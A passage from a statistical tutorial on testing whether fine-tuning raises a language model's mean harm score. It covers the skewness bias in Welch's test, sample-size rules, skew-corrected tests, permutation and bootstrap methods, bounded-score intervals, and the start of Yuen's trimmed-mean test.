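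De Winter objects that equal means with unequal variances are often implausible, because a change in the mean usually comes with changes in variance and skewness. This describes fine-tuning fairly well, and it makes the example's exact null hypothesis unlikely. But the same imbalance also affects small real changes. Suppose that 5.2% of the fine-tuned scores are ones, so that mean harm has risen slightly, to 0.052. Welch's test would then give a significant fall in about 4.6% of evaluations and a significant rise in about 1.3%, so most of the significant results would have the wrong sign.

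The direction depends on which model has the rare severe scores. If the baseline occasionally gave a very harmful answer and the fine-tuned model's scores were all mild, the skewness would be negative and the test would too often indicate an increase in harm. In safety work, fine-tuning more commonly adds a few severe answers to a model that had almost none.

### When the errors cancel

The difference in sample means has zero skewness when both models' scores have the same third central moment and the samples are the same size, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels the skewness. Comparing two equal-sized samples from a single model is therefore a poor check on the test. The tails will look balanced even if the scores are very skewed, and the imbalance will appear only when fine-tuning changes the shape of the distribution.

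Skewness can bias Welch's test even when both distributions are the same, if the sample sizes differ, because the smaller sample contributes more skewness to the difference in means. Gong and colleagues tested this on the time that users of a video platform spent live streaming. These data resemble harm scores because most users have a value of zero and a few stream for hours. In each of 10,000 simulated experiments, they drew 2,000 treatment users and 200 control users from the same data. Welch's test gave a false increase in 5.4% of the experiments and a false decrease in 1.0%. A tester who compared a large fine-tuned sample with a small baseline sample from the same skewed distribution would likewise get too many false findings of added harm. If the baseline sample were the larger one, the tester would get too many false findings of reduced harm.

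In a two-sided test, the first-order errors also cancel in the total false-positive rate, because one tail gains what the other loses. The remaining, second-order error shrinks as 1/N, where N is the total number of scores, but the error in each tail shrinks only as 1/√N. The total rate can therefore be close to 5% even when the tails are unbalanced.

Most simulation studies publish only the total rejection rate across both tails, so their reassuring results should be read with care. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* drew 1,000 scores per group from skewed gamma distributions with equal means. For skewness from 1 to 4 and standard deviations that differed by 5% to 25%, the t-test rejected between 4.4% and 5.7% of the time. In the two-model example, by contrast, one standard deviation is more than four times the other. If both groups had a skewness of 4 and their standard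 deviations differed by 25%, the first-order formula gives an error of only about a quarter of a percentage point in each tail. The study therefore doesn't test cases where fine-tuning substantially changes the shape of the score distribution.

Other simulations found larger errors in the total. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) examined t-tests on differences between search systems. With 50 differences, the Type I error rate was usually close to 5% but reached about 10% under extreme asymmetry, and it returned to 5% with 500 or more. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* cites a comparison in which Welch's test had an error rate of up to 8.3% for two lognormal distributions with unequal variances. (A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normal.)

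### How many scores are enough

Since the first-order tail error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many scores. Gong and colleagues turn this into a rule for the minimum total sample size. Let a₁ be the tail error multiplied by √N, which stays constant as long as the ratio of the sample sizes does, and let ε be the largest acceptable error in either tail. The rule is

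N ≥ (a₁/ε)².

In the two-model example, a₁ is 0.0229 × √400, or about 0.457. Keeping each tail within half a percentage point of 2.5% therefore requires about 8,400 scores, 4,200 per model. Allowing an error of a full percentage point reduces the total to about 2,100. Both totals far exceed the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT and the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote.

The number of severe answers matters more than the number of prompts. If the baseline scores barely vary and a small share p of the fine-tuned scores are ones, the skewness of the difference is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of ones. To keep the tail error within half a percentage point, the skewness must be below about 0.06, which requires nearly 300 ones. If 1% of answers were severe, the tester would need about 28,000 prompts per model.

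The rule depends on population moments that the tester has to estimate. In a small evaluation, the estimates depend on whether the sample includes any severe answers. If it includes none, all the fine-tuned scores are 0 and give no useful estimate of the true skewness. Gong and colleagues suggest using data from earlier experiments. A tester could similarly use scores from earlier fine-tuning runs, provided that those runs produced similar kinds of harm.

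Gong and colleagues give a second rule that accounts for kurtosis. They illustrate both rules with lognormal data, a treatment group five times the size of the control group, and a tolerance of one percentage point. The rule based on skewness alone requires 8,712 observations in total, and the rule with kurtosis requires 5,986. In simulations with 5,988 observations, the upper tail contained 3.4% of the results and the lower tail 1.7%, both within the tolerance.

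The lower threshold is less reliable than this agreement suggests. At 5,986 observations, the paper's expansion puts the lower-tail probability one percentage point below 2.5%, but the upper-tail probability about 1.4 points above it. By the same equations, keeping both tails within the tolerance requires about 11,000 observations, more than either published threshold. The simulated error in the upper tail was smaller than the expansion predicts, so 5,986 may be enough for these data. For the two-model example, the same calculation raises the requirement from 8,400 scores to about 9,800. A tester should therefore treat 8,400 as a rough minimum, and use a corrected p-value or a resampling method if they can't collect that many scores.

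## Skew-corrected tests of the mean

Few evaluations have the 8,400 scores that Welch's test needs in the two-model example. With fewer scores, a tester can estimate the skewness from the data and correct for it by adjusting the p-value, the critical value or the test statistic.

To compare these corrections, suppose that 17 of 200 fine-tuned scores are 1 and the rest are 0, while half of the 200 baseline scores are 0 and half are 0.1. The sample means are 0.085 and 0.05, and the standard error of their difference is 0.0201. Welch's t is therefore 0.035 / 0.0201 = 1.74, and the one-sided p-value for an increase in harm is 0.041.

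### Corrections for a single sample

The first corrections compared one sample with a fixed mean. Johnson (1978) modified the ordinary one-sample t, which is the sample mean minus the fixed mean, divided by s/√n. Let g be the skewness of the sample mean, which is the skewness of the scores divided by √n. Johnson's statistic is

t + (g/6)(1 + 2t²).

The added term follows from the tail-error formula in the previous section. Skewness raises the probability that t falls below a value x by about φ(x)(g/6)(2x² + 1). Adding a small amount d to the statistic lowers this probability by about φ(x)d, so the two effects cancel if d is (g/6)(2x² + 1). For right-skewed scores, the correction makes increases easier to detect and decreases harder.

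If we treat the baseline mean of 0.05 as known, we can check the correction against an exact p-value. The 17 ones give t = 1.77 and g = 0.21, and Johnson's statistic is 2.03. The correction lowers the one-sided normal p-value from 0.038 to 0.021. If mean harm had not changed, each fine-tuned score would be 1 with probability 0.05, so the exact p-value is the binomial probability of 17 or more ones, which is 0.024. The corrected p-value is much closer to this than the uncorrected one.

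Johnson suggested his tests for distributions as asymmetric as the exponential, which has a skewness of 2, and for samples as small as 13. Sutton (1993), in *Computer-intensive methods for tests about the mean of an asymmetrical distribution*, confirmed that Johnson's procedure is preferable to the t-test for one-sided tests of skewed data. It has a lower Type I error rate where the t-test's is inflated, and more power elsewhere. But it can be inaccurate when a small sample comes from a severely skewed distribution.

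A more basic flaw in Johnson's statistic is that the added term grows with t², so it can outweigh t itself when t is very negative. Suppose only 2 of the 200 fine-tuned scores were ones. The sample mean would be 0.01, far below 0.05, and t would be −5.67. With g estimated at 0.70, Johnson's statistic would be +1.97, which would indicate a significant increase in harm.

Hall (1992) repaired this by adding a cubic term:

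t + (g/6)(1 + 2t²) + g²t³/27.

Hall's statistic equals ((1 + gt/3)³ − 1)/g + g/6, which always increases with t, so stronger evidence can't produce a weaker result. With 2 ones, the statistic is −1.36. This has the right sign but is still far too small in magnitude, because the binomial probability of 2 or fewer ones is only 0.002.

Chen (1995) instead concentrated on detecting an increase in the mean of right-skewed data. With a = g/6, his statistic is

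t + a(1 + 2t²) + 4a²(t + 2t³).

The first two terms are Johnson's, and the third raises a positive statistic further. EnvStats' *Chen's Modified One-Sided t-test for Skewed Distributions*, the documentation for an implementation in the programming language R, applies it to 60 measurements of a chemical. Of these, 53 lie between 16 and 35, and the other seven lie between 97 and 119. The test asks whether the mean exceeds 30. The ordinary t is 1.29, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, and Chen's statistic is 1.57, with a p-value of about 0.06. (The page gives the denominator of a as 6n, but its own output requires 6√n.)

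Chen's test is only for increases in right-skewed data or decreases in left-skewed data, and it has no two-sided version. According to EnvStats, a test for an increase corresponds to a lower confidence limit for the mean, yet two technical guides used the method to calculate an upper limit. Sakdajivacharoen and Verathaworn (2003), in *Confidence intervals for means of positively skewed distributions*, preferred Chen's statistic for lower limits and Johnson's for upper and two-sided ones. In the case with 17 ones and a known baseline mean, Chen's statistic is 2.09 and the p-value is 0.018, which slightly overstates the evidence.

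### The expansion for two samples

For two models, g becomes the skewness of the difference in sample means, which is 0.20 in the 17-of-200 case by the formula in the previous section. *More accurate two sample comparisons for skewed populations* (Tong, 2017) derives a first-order expansion for the two-sample t-test and uses it to build tests with corrected critical values, for equal and for unequal variances. Tong's three transformations of the statistic apply only to the pooled test, so corrections based on Welch's statistic are more useful here.

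The Edgeworth expansion approximates the probability that Welch's statistic is at most t, if the means are equal, by

G(t) = Φ(t) + φ(t)(q₁(t) + q₂(t)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The first-order term is

q₁(t) = (g/6)(2t² + 1).

The second-order term also depends on κ, the excess kurtosis of the difference in means, which is its kurtosis minus the normal value of 3. With n scores per model, it is

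q₂(t) = (κ/12)(t³ − 3t) − (g²/18)(t⁵ + 2t³ − 3t) − r(t)

r(t) = ((varX² + varY²)(t³ + 3t) + 4 varX varY t) / (4n(varX + varY)²).

The last part, r(t), allows for the fact that the test estimates both variances. It is present even when the scores are normal.

An expansion of order 0 uses only Φ(t), and its error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of scores. Order 1 adds q₁, and the error shrinks as 1/N. Order 2 also adds the second correction term, and the error shrinks as 1/N^1.5. These rates assume that the samples are independent and that the scores have enough finite moments and satisfy Cramér's smoothness condition. Scores on a bounded scale always have finite moments, but ratings and yes-or-no labels don't satisfy the smoothness condition.

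### Correcting the p-value

Gong and colleagues use the sample skewness and kurtosis in the expansion. They set values of G(t) below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, then calculate the two-sided p-value as twice the smaller of G(t) and 1 − G(t).

In the 17-of-200 case, the first-order term lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.041 to 0.020, and the second-order term raises it to 0.025. Together they lower the two-sided p-value from 0.083 under Welch's test to 0.050, so a change that was not significant at the 5% level becomes borderline.

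Gong and colleagues tested the corrected p-value on the lognormal and live-streaming data described earlier, and on the number of videos that users of the same platform published. Both groups again came from the same distribution, so every rejection was false. The treatment group was five times the size of the control group for the first two datasets and ten times for the third. These are the false increases at the smallest sample sizes, from 10,000 simulated experiments each, where the nominal rate is 2.5%:

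| Data | Total sample size | Welch's test | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1,500 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Videos published | 9,000 | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Live streaming | 2,200 | 5.4% | 3.5% |

The correction worked better in the lower tail, where it raised the rate of false decreases from 1.0–1.2% to 2.2–2.5%. In the upper tail, it removed between a third and two thirds of the error. For videos published, the corrected test's error was 1.6 percentage points with 9,000 users and 1.3 points with 12,000, although the paper states that the test stays within one point of the nominal rate even in small samples. The error fell below one point at 18,000 users, whereas Welch's test still had an error of about one point at 48,000.

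The remaining error probably arises because small samples from a heavy-tailed distribution usually miss its largest values, so the skewness estimate and the correction are too small. The number of videos published had a skewness of about 15. Harm scores have an upper limit, which restricts how much one answer missing from the sample can matter.

### Correcting the critical value

*Transformation tests and their asymptotic power in two-sample comparisons* (Zhang and Wang, 2021) develops two kinds of test for skewed populations with unequal variances. The TCFU test keeps Welch's statistic and corrects its critical values with a Cornish–Fisher expansion, which inverts an Edgeworth expansion to approximate the cut-off for a given tail probability. The TT tests transform the statistic and keep the normal critical values.

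Zhang and Wang (2020) provide both in the R package *tcftt* and describe them as especially useful for moderate-sized samples. The code in *R/functions.R* carries out the TCFU test in four steps.

1. Calculate Welch's t as the first sample's mean minus the second's, divided by the standard error. To make a positive t mean more harm, the tester must enter the fine-tuned scores first.
2. Estimate the skewness and kurtosis of each sample.
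3. Start with the normal critical value z, such as 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. Order 0 uses z itself, and order 1 uses z − q₁(z). Order 2, the default, uses z − q₁ + q₁q₁′ − zq₁²/2 − q₂, where every term is evaluated at z and q₁′ = 2gz/3 is the slope of q₁.
4. Reject equal means in favor of an increase if t is at least as large as the cut-off. Report 1 − G(t) as the p-value.

In the 17-of-200 case, the cut-off for a one-sided 5% test falls from 1.645 to 1.43 with order 1 and to 1.48 with order 2. Welch's t of 1.74 exceeds all three. For a two-sided 5% test, the order-1 cut-offs are −2.25 and 1.67 instead of −1.96 and 1.96, so t must be further from zero to show a decrease than to show an increase.

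The two-sided p-value in the package doesn't match these cut-offs. The code adds the probability below −|t| to the probability above |t|, and the first-order corrections in the two tails cancel because they are equal and opposite. With order 1, the function rejects equal means in the 17-of-200 case but reports a p-value of 0.081, which has no skewness correction. A tester who needs a two-sided p-value should double the smaller tail probability, as Gong and colleagues do.

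### Transforming the statistic

The four TT tests use different transformations. In terms of g, t and the total number of scores N, the code calculates:

| Test | Transformed statistic | Value for 17 of 200 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT1 | t + (g/6)(1 + 2t²) + g²t³/27 | 1.99 | 0.023 |
| TT2 | (3√N/2g)(exp(2gt/(3√N)) − 1) + g/6 | 1.79 | 0.037 |
| TT3 | t + t²/√N + t³/(3N) + g/6 | 1.93 | 0.027 |
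| TT4 | (3/2g)(exp(2gt/3) − 1) + g/6 | 2.00 | 0.023 |

TT1 through TT4 all always increase with t. TT1 is Hall's cubic transformation applied to Welch's statistic, and TT4 replaces the cubic with an exponential curve that is nearly the same when gt is small. The t² term in TT2 is √N times smaller than in TT1, and √N is 20 here. TT2 therefore adds little beyond the constant g/6, and its p-value stays close to the uncorrected 0.041.

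The choice among them depends on A = g√N, which the package calls relative skewness. The documentation in *R/functions.R* recommends TT3 if A is above 3, and TT1 or TT4 otherwise. TT3 is TT1 with A fixed at 3 in the t² and t³ terms, which limits the correction when the estimated skewness is very large. Here A is 4.0, so the recommendation is TT3.

TT3 always assumes positive skewness in these terms, so the order of the samples matters. If the tester enters the baseline scores first and tests for a decrease, the question is the same but the p-value changes from 0.027 to 0.052. TT1 and TT4 give the same answer in either order. The function also reports the upper-tail p-value whichever alternative the tester chooses. For a test of a decrease, the correct p-value is one minus the reported value. For a two-sided test, it is twice the smaller of the reported value and one minus that value.

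Zhang and Wang compare the tests both by simulation and with formulas for their power that are accurate to order 1/n. Such comparisons have to take account of error rates, because a test that rejects too often also looks more powerful. The package includes an adjustment for tests whose Type I error rate exceeds 5%:

adjusted power = Φ(Φ⁻¹(power) − Φ⁻¹(error rate) + Φ⁻¹(0.05)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the normal curve. A test with 80% power and a 6% error rate has an adjusted power of 77%, or 73% under an alternative formula in the same package. Small differences in adjusted power are therefore weak grounds for choosing one test over another.

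### Error rates in the two-model example

Direct calculation shows how much the corrections help when each model has 200 scores. The first two columns of results give the rates of false findings when the means are equal, and the nominal rate for each is 2.5%. The last column gives the chance of detecting an increase when 8% of the fine-tuned scores are ones.

| Two-sided 5% test | False decrease | False increase | Detects the increase |
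|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's test | 5.8% | 0.9% | 28% |
| TT1 (Hall's cubic) | 0.6% | 2.2% | 40% |
| Corrected p-value, second order | about 2% | about 2% | about 39% |

Both corrections bring the rate of false increases close to its nominal level and detect the real increase in about four evaluations out of ten. This is a considerable gain for a safety evaluation because it requires no additional prompts. TT1 overcorrects in the other tail because Hall's curve is nearly flat for strongly negative values of t. As a result, TT1 would often fail to confirm that fine-tuning had made a model safer.

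The second-order p-value has better balance than TT1 for these two distributions, but this advantage may not hold for the heavy-tailed data on which Gong and colleagues found errors of more than one point.

### When severe answers are few

All these corrections depend on an estimate of g, and a few severe scores largely determine that estimate. In the two-model example, the true value of g is 0.27, but a sample with 5 scores of 1 would give an estimate of 0.37, and a sample with 15 would give 0.22.

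This affects the 17-of-200 case too. If the means were equal, Welch's statistic would reach 1.74 or more in 2.0% of evaluations. (The binomial answer of 0.024 is slightly different because it treats the baseline mean as known.) The first-order p-value is also 0.020, but this agreement is partly luck. The sample has more ones than we would expect under the null hypothesis, so its estimate of g is too low. The second-order formula does worse here only because it uses this estimate. With the true value of g, it would give 0.021, and the first-order formula would give 0.013.

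The corrections fail when a sample has no severe scores. Suppose 1% of fine-tuned answers score 1 and the rest score 0, while baseline answers score 0 or 0.02 with equal probability, so both means are 0.01. About 13% of samples of 200 fine-tuned scores contain no 1s. The estimated variance of the fine-tuned scores is then zero, and if the baseline sample is split equally between 0 and 0.02, Welch's t is about −14. The skewness estimate requires dividing zero by zero, so the functions in *tcftt* return no p-value. If the tester sets the skewness to zero instead, the correction disappears and the result indicates a very large fall in harm.

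The expansions can also fail when the evidence is strong. With 21 ones out of 200, Welch's t is 2.50 and the first-order p-value is −0.0007. The TCFU function returns it unchanged, while the rule that Gong and colleagues use would set it to zero. The second-order p-value is 0.003, which is more sensible. A tester should therefore avoid the first-order formula for small p-values and shouldn't read a p-value of zero as certainty.

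Accuracy is also limited because the expansions describe a smooth curve, while the number of ones can change only in whole steps. If the fine-tuned model's true share of ones were 5%, the probability of exactly 17 ones in 200 would be 0.012, more than half the size of the first-order correction. The corrections can still work well even though the smoothness condition fails. For 16, 17 and 18 ones, TT1 gives one-sided p-values of 0.041, 0.023 and 0.013, close to the binomial values of 0.044, 0.024 and 0.012.

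Toxicity probabilities are less affected. Even if many answers score exactly 0, the distribution satisfies Cramér's condition as long as the remaining scores vary continuously.

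## Permutation, bootstrap and bounded-score tests

The skew corrections use a formula for the distribution of Welch's t that requires an estimate of skewness. Permutation and bootstrap tests instead build a reference distribution from the scores. Bounded-score tests use only the fact that every score lies between 0 and 1.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test asks how often a random relabelling of the scores gives a result as large as the actual one.

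1. Calculate a statistic, such as Ȳ − X̄, from the actual samples.
2. Pool all the scores, shuffle them, and deal out nX as "baseline" and nY as "fine-tuned".
3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the shuffle B times, for example 999 times.
4. The one-sided p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as the actual one) / (B + 1).

The permutation test controls the Type I error rate at any sample size if the scores are independent and the two distributions are equal. Every assignment of the pooled scores to the two models is then equally likely, so the actual assignment is equivalent to another random shuffle. Its statistic is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the sorted list, where B is the number of shuffles and ties are broken at random. With 999 shuffles, the p-value can be 0.05 or less only if the actual statistic is among the top 50 of 1,000, which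 happens with probability at most 5%. Harm scores produce many ties, which make the test slightly conservative. Chung and Romano randomize the decision at the boundary to make the rate exactly 5%.

This argument holds for any statistic, but the test's power depends on which one is used. In the 17-of-200 case, a permutation test on the difference in means gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.044, close to the 0.041 from Welch's test. If the statistic is the number of fine-tuned scores above 0.5, the p-value is about 0.000005, because a shuffle almost never puts all 17 scores of 1 in the fine-tuned sample.

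### The wrong variance for a test of means

Equal means do not make every relabelling equally likely, so the proof doesn't apply to that null hypothesis. The error is easy to calculate. Each shuffled sample is nearly a random sample from the pooled scores. If the means are equal, the variance of the pooled scores is (nX varX + nY varY) / (nX + nY). Multiplying this by (1/nX + 1/nY) gives the variance of the shuffled difference:

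shuffled variance = varX/nY + varY/nX

true variance = varX/nX + varY/nY.

Shuffling divides each model's variance by the other model's sample size instead of its own. The two formulas agree only if the sample sizes or the variances are equal. With 1,000 baseline and 100 fine-tuned scores in the two-model example, shuffling gives about the same standard error as Student's test, so the normal approximation again puts the false rejection rate at about 45%. Summing over the possible samples instead of using the approximation gives about 40%.

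The tester can fix this by using a studentized statistic, Welch's t, in step 1 and recalculating both sample variances after every shuffle. In research on censored data, Neuhaus found in 1993 that studentizing could make a permutation test valid for unequal distributions. Janssen extended this result to means in 1997, and Chung and Romano later extended it to a general class of parameters. In large samples, the shuffled t is approximately standard normal, and so is the actual t if the means are equal. The test's error rate therefore approaches 5% as the samples grow, even when only the means are equal. When the whole distributions are equal, the test is still exact at any sample size. It also has the same large-sample power against small changes as a test with a normal cut-off. *Randomization Inference* (2024) reports that the studentized test rejected at approximately the correct rate in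 simulations that varied the relative sizes of two groups.

When the two score distributions differ, this guarantee holds only for large samples, because both distributions of t approach normality only as the samples grow. Chung and Romano simulated tests of medians for two normal distributions with equal medians and different spreads. With samples of 13 and 21, the one-sided 5% test rejected 14.6% of the time with studentizing and 15.2% without. With 401 scores in each sample, the rates were 5.3% and 22.5%.

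Studentizing does not correct for skewness either. With equal sample sizes, exchanging the two labels reverses the sign of t, so the reference distribution is symmetric around zero even when the actual distribution of t is not. Studentizing also leaves the p-value unchanged in this case. The total variation in the pooled scores is fixed, so sX² + sY² falls as the difference in means grows in size, and t always increases with the difference. Both permutation tests therefore rank the shuffles in the same order. With 200 scores per model in the two-model example, both give about 6% false decreases and under 1% false increases, much like Welch's test.

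### Resampling each model separately

The bootstrap keeps the two models apart, so it doesn't assume that their distributions are equal. The percentile bootstrap has four steps.

1. Draw nX scores with replacement from the baseline sample and nY from the fine-tuned sample.
2. Calculate the difference in means for these resamples.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval, and reject equal means if it excludes zero.

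The bootstrap-t, or studentized bootstrap, resamples Welch's t instead.

1. Calculate the actual difference d and its standard error se.
2. Resample both models as before, and calculate the new difference d* and its standard error se*.
3. Calculate t* = (d* − d)/se*, and repeat several thousand times.
4. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*, written q₁ and q₂. The 95% interval runs from d − q₂ se to d − q₁ se.

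The bootstrap-t adapts to skewness because its resamples reproduce the link between low means and small standard errors that skews Welch's t, so t* has a similarly long lower tail. The percentile bootstrap captures the skewness of the sample means but not this link. By the first-order Edgeworth formulas, it makes about a third of the necessary adjustment. For the 17-of-200 case, the same formulas give these approximate 95% intervals for the increase in mean harm:

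| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's test | −0.005 | 0.075 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −0.003 | 0.076 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.001 | 0.080 |

The coverage error of one-sided bootstrap-t intervals shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for simpler bootstrap intervals. The faster rate again depends on Cramér's condition.

Some summaries of harm scores, unlike the mean, have no formula for their standard error. The usual solution is to estimate it by resampling each resample, often hundreds of times. *Studentized cheap bootstrap* (He, Lam and Yan, 2026) shows that three to five inner resamples are enough. The method estimates se* from the spread of the inner resamples' values around d*, and estimates se for the original data in the same way. Both estimates are noisy, but the noise affects t and t* alike, so the percentiles of t* account for it. With 79 outer and 5 inner resamples,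 the method calculates the statistic 480 times, compared with about 16,000 times for 200 inner resamples.

Their proofs cover smooth functions of means from a single sample and show that one-sided intervals keep the 1/n rate. In simulations with skewed data and as few as 10 observations, coverage was closer to 95% than with unstudentized bootstraps, although the intervals were wide with only one or two inner resamples. For a plain difference in means, the method has no advantage over the ordinary bootstrap-t.

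All of these bootstraps fail when the sample contains no extreme scores, because a resample can't contain a score that the sample lacks. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, use this to show that the worst-case coverage over all distributions on [0, 1] is zero. Suppose a score is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If all n scores are 0, every resample is also all zeros, and the interval contains only 0, although the true mean is p. The probability of such a sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as p approaches zero. A studentized permutation test fails on the same samples, since shuffling can't produce the missing scores either.

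### Why some limit on the scores is necessary

A better resampling scheme can't solve this problem in general. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that if a test of a mean has a Type I error rate of at most 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is also at most 5% against every alternative.

The proof changes the mean by adding an extreme score so rare that the sample probably won't contain it. Suppose a test of whether mean harm exceeds 0.05 has 80% power when the true mean is 0.08. Replace one score in 10,000, on average, with −299.92. The mean falls to exactly 0.05, so the null hypothesis is true. A sample of 200 has a 0.9999²⁰⁰, or 98%, chance of containing no replacement scores, and without them the test can't distinguish the two distributions. It therefore rejects the true null hypothesis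 at least 0.98 × 80%, or 78%, of the time. Making the replacement score rarer and more extreme brings this rate as close to 80% as we like. For the t-test, *On the T-test* (2020) shows that no sample size makes it valid for all distributions with a finite variance.

A scale from 0 to 1 rules out scores like −299.92. The lowest possible replacement is now 0, and 37.5% of the scores would have to change to 0 to bring the mean from 0.08 down to 0.05. A sample of 200 would practically never miss them all. Zhu and Duchi (2026) point out in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that only the lower limit matters for this question.

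A decrease in harm is harder to establish, because a few scores of 1 missing from the sample could cancel it. If the mean appears to have fallen from 0.05 to 0.04, replacing about 1% of the scores with ones would bring it back to 0.05, but 12% of samples of 200 would include none of those ones. A valid test is still possible because the scores are bounded, but the absence of severe answers isn't strong evidence until the sample is large.

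### Intervals for bounded scores

Hoeffding's interval is the simplest with guaranteed coverage at every sample size. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and the limits are

X̄ ± √(log(2/α) / (2n)).

The interval's width doesn't depend on the spread of the scores, so it is the same for a model that always scores 0 as for one that scores 0 or 1 equally often.

Empirical Bernstein intervals estimate the variance from the data. In the version by Maurer and Pontil, the half-width is

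√(2s² log(4/α)/n) + 7 log(4/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The first term depends on the sample variance s². The second accounts for error in estimating that variance and dominates in small samples. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) give a tighter version in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. Their method processes the scores in order and sets the weight of each new score using only earlier ones.

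Their main method tests every possible mean m with a series of bets. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each score by 1 + λ(X − m). A positive λ is a bet that the mean is above m, and a negative λ is a bet that it is below. The tester may choose λ based on earlier scores, within limits that keep the capital from becoming negative. If the true mean is m, each bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the capital reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so the tester can exclude m if the capital reaches 20. A two-sided interval splits the capital between bets in both directions. The guarantee holds even if the tester checks the capital after every score, which makes sequential tests possible.

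Zhu and Duchi study a related p-value for a fixed sample size. It is 1 divided by the largest final capital that any constant bet could have earned on the scores. The argument from Markov's inequality does not apply, because the bet is chosen after seeing all the scores, but they prove that the p-value is still valid, as Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003.

We can compare these methods on 200 scores with a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0475. This is the largest possible variance for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, so 10 scores must be 1 and the rest 0.

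| Method | 95% interval | Length | Coverage guaranteed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.020 to 0.080 | 0.060 | large samples only |
| Exact binomial | 0.024 to 0.090 | 0.066 | yes-or-no scores |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.146 | 0.146 | all scores in [0, 1] |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | 0 to 0.147 | 0.147 | all scores in [0, 1] |
| Empirical Bernstein (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 0 to 0.106 | 0.106 | all scores in [0, 1] |
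| Betting | 0.015 to 0.103 | 0.088 | all scores in [0, 1] |
| Best constant bet (Zhu and Duchi) | 0.019 to 0.103 | 0.084 | all scores in [0, 1] |

The results for Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's two methods are approximate because they depend on the order of the scores. The betting row uses fixed bets, set to the values their rule gives for a variance of 0.0475. Maurer and Pontil's interval is no better than Hoeffding's here because its second term alone is 0.051. Betting removes much of the excess length, and its interval can be asymmetric, which suits skewed scores.

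Romano and Wolf construct an interval with guaranteed coverage for every distribution on [0, 1] and prove that its length approaches that of the normal interval as the sample grows. For uniformly distributed scores, an earlier method by Anderson gave an interval about 2.4 times as long as the normal interval, which is equivalent to discarding more than four fifths of the sample. But at 200 scores, even the shortest general interval in the table is 40% longer than the normal one.

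### Comparing two models with a guarantee

A simple test calculates a 97.5% interval for each model's mean and rejects equal means if the intervals don't overlap. The chance of wrongly rejecting equal means is at most 5%, but the test loses a lot of power. In the two-model example, the best-constant-bet intervals would show an increase only if at least about 27 of the 200 fine-tuned scores were ones, which has a probability below 1% when the true share is 8%.

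Pairing the scores works much better. If the samples are the same size, the tester can pair each fine-tuned score with a baseline score at random, before looking at either. If mean harm has not increased, 1 + Y − X is never negative and has a mean of at most 1, which are the conditions that Zhu and Duchi require. The p-value for an increase in harm is then

1 / (the largest value of Π(1 + λ(Yᵢ − Xᵢ)) for λ from 0 to 1),

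where Π means the product over all pairs. For a decrease in harm, the tester swaps X and Y. A two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of the two.

In the 17-of-200 case, the one-sided p-value is about 0.13 (varying slightly with the pairing), compared with 0.041 for Welch's test and about 0.024 for an accurate calculation. With 200 scores per model and 8% ones, the two-sided 5% test detects the increase in about 17% of evaluations, compared with 28% for Welch's test and 40% for Hall's cubic correction in the previous section. For 80% power, the test needs about 860 prompts per model, against about 620 for Welch's test. When the means are equal, this test falsely reports an increase in only about 0.3% of evaluations, far below the permitted 2.5%, so much of the lost power comes from protecting against worse distributions.

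Zhu and Duchi's second p-value may recover some of this power. It extends the exact binomial test to all nonnegative scores and, unlike the best-constant-bet p-value, attains the best possible large-sample power against small increases. The smaller of the two p-values is valid without any correction for choosing between them. In Zhu and Duchi's experiments, using the smaller p-value gave substantially more power than the betting and empirical Bernstein methods.

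The guarantee is most valuable when severe answers are few or absent. In the earlier example, 1% of fine-tuned answers score 1 and both means are 0.01. About 13% of samples contain no ones, and Welch's t is then about −14. For such a sample, the paired test compares 200 fine-tuned zeros with 100 baseline scores of 0 and 100 of 0.02. Its p-value for a decrease is 1/1.02¹⁰⁰, or 0.138, which is close to the probability of missing every severe answer. A developer who wants to claim that fine-tuning made a model safer should therefore accept the loss of power, as should a tester who uses a very strict significance level, where the Edgeworth corrections break down.

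In routine screening for added harm, however, missing a real increase is usually worse than investigating a false alarm, and a skew-corrected test detects the example's increase more than twice as often. If the scores are yes-or-no labels, an exact binomial method gives a finite-sample guarantee with a much smaller loss of power.

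## Trimmed-mean and rank tests

Skew corrections, bootstraps and bounded-score tests are all meant to compare means with the correct error rate. Trimmed-mean and rank tests compare something other than the mean, which limits the effect of a few extreme scores and keeps the results stable on skewed data. With harm scores, however, those extreme scores may reflect the damage that the tester is looking for.

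### Yuen's test

A trimmed mean is the average of the scores left after removing the same fixed share of the lowest and highest scores. Yuen (1974) adapted Welch's test to trimmed means. For n scores and a trimming share γ at each end, the calculation has four steps.

1. Sort the scores and remove the g lowest and the g highest, where g is γn rounded down. The average of the h = n − 2g remaining scores is the trimmed mean.
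2. Return to the full sample and Winsorize it: replace the g lowest scores with the lowest one that survived trimming, and the g highest with the highest survivor. The sample variance of these n values is the Winsorized variance, s_w².
3. Estimate the variance of the trimmed mean as d = (n − 1)s_w² / (h(h − 1)).
4. Repeat this for the other model, and calculate

t = (trimmed mean of Y − trimmed mean of X) / √(dX + dY)

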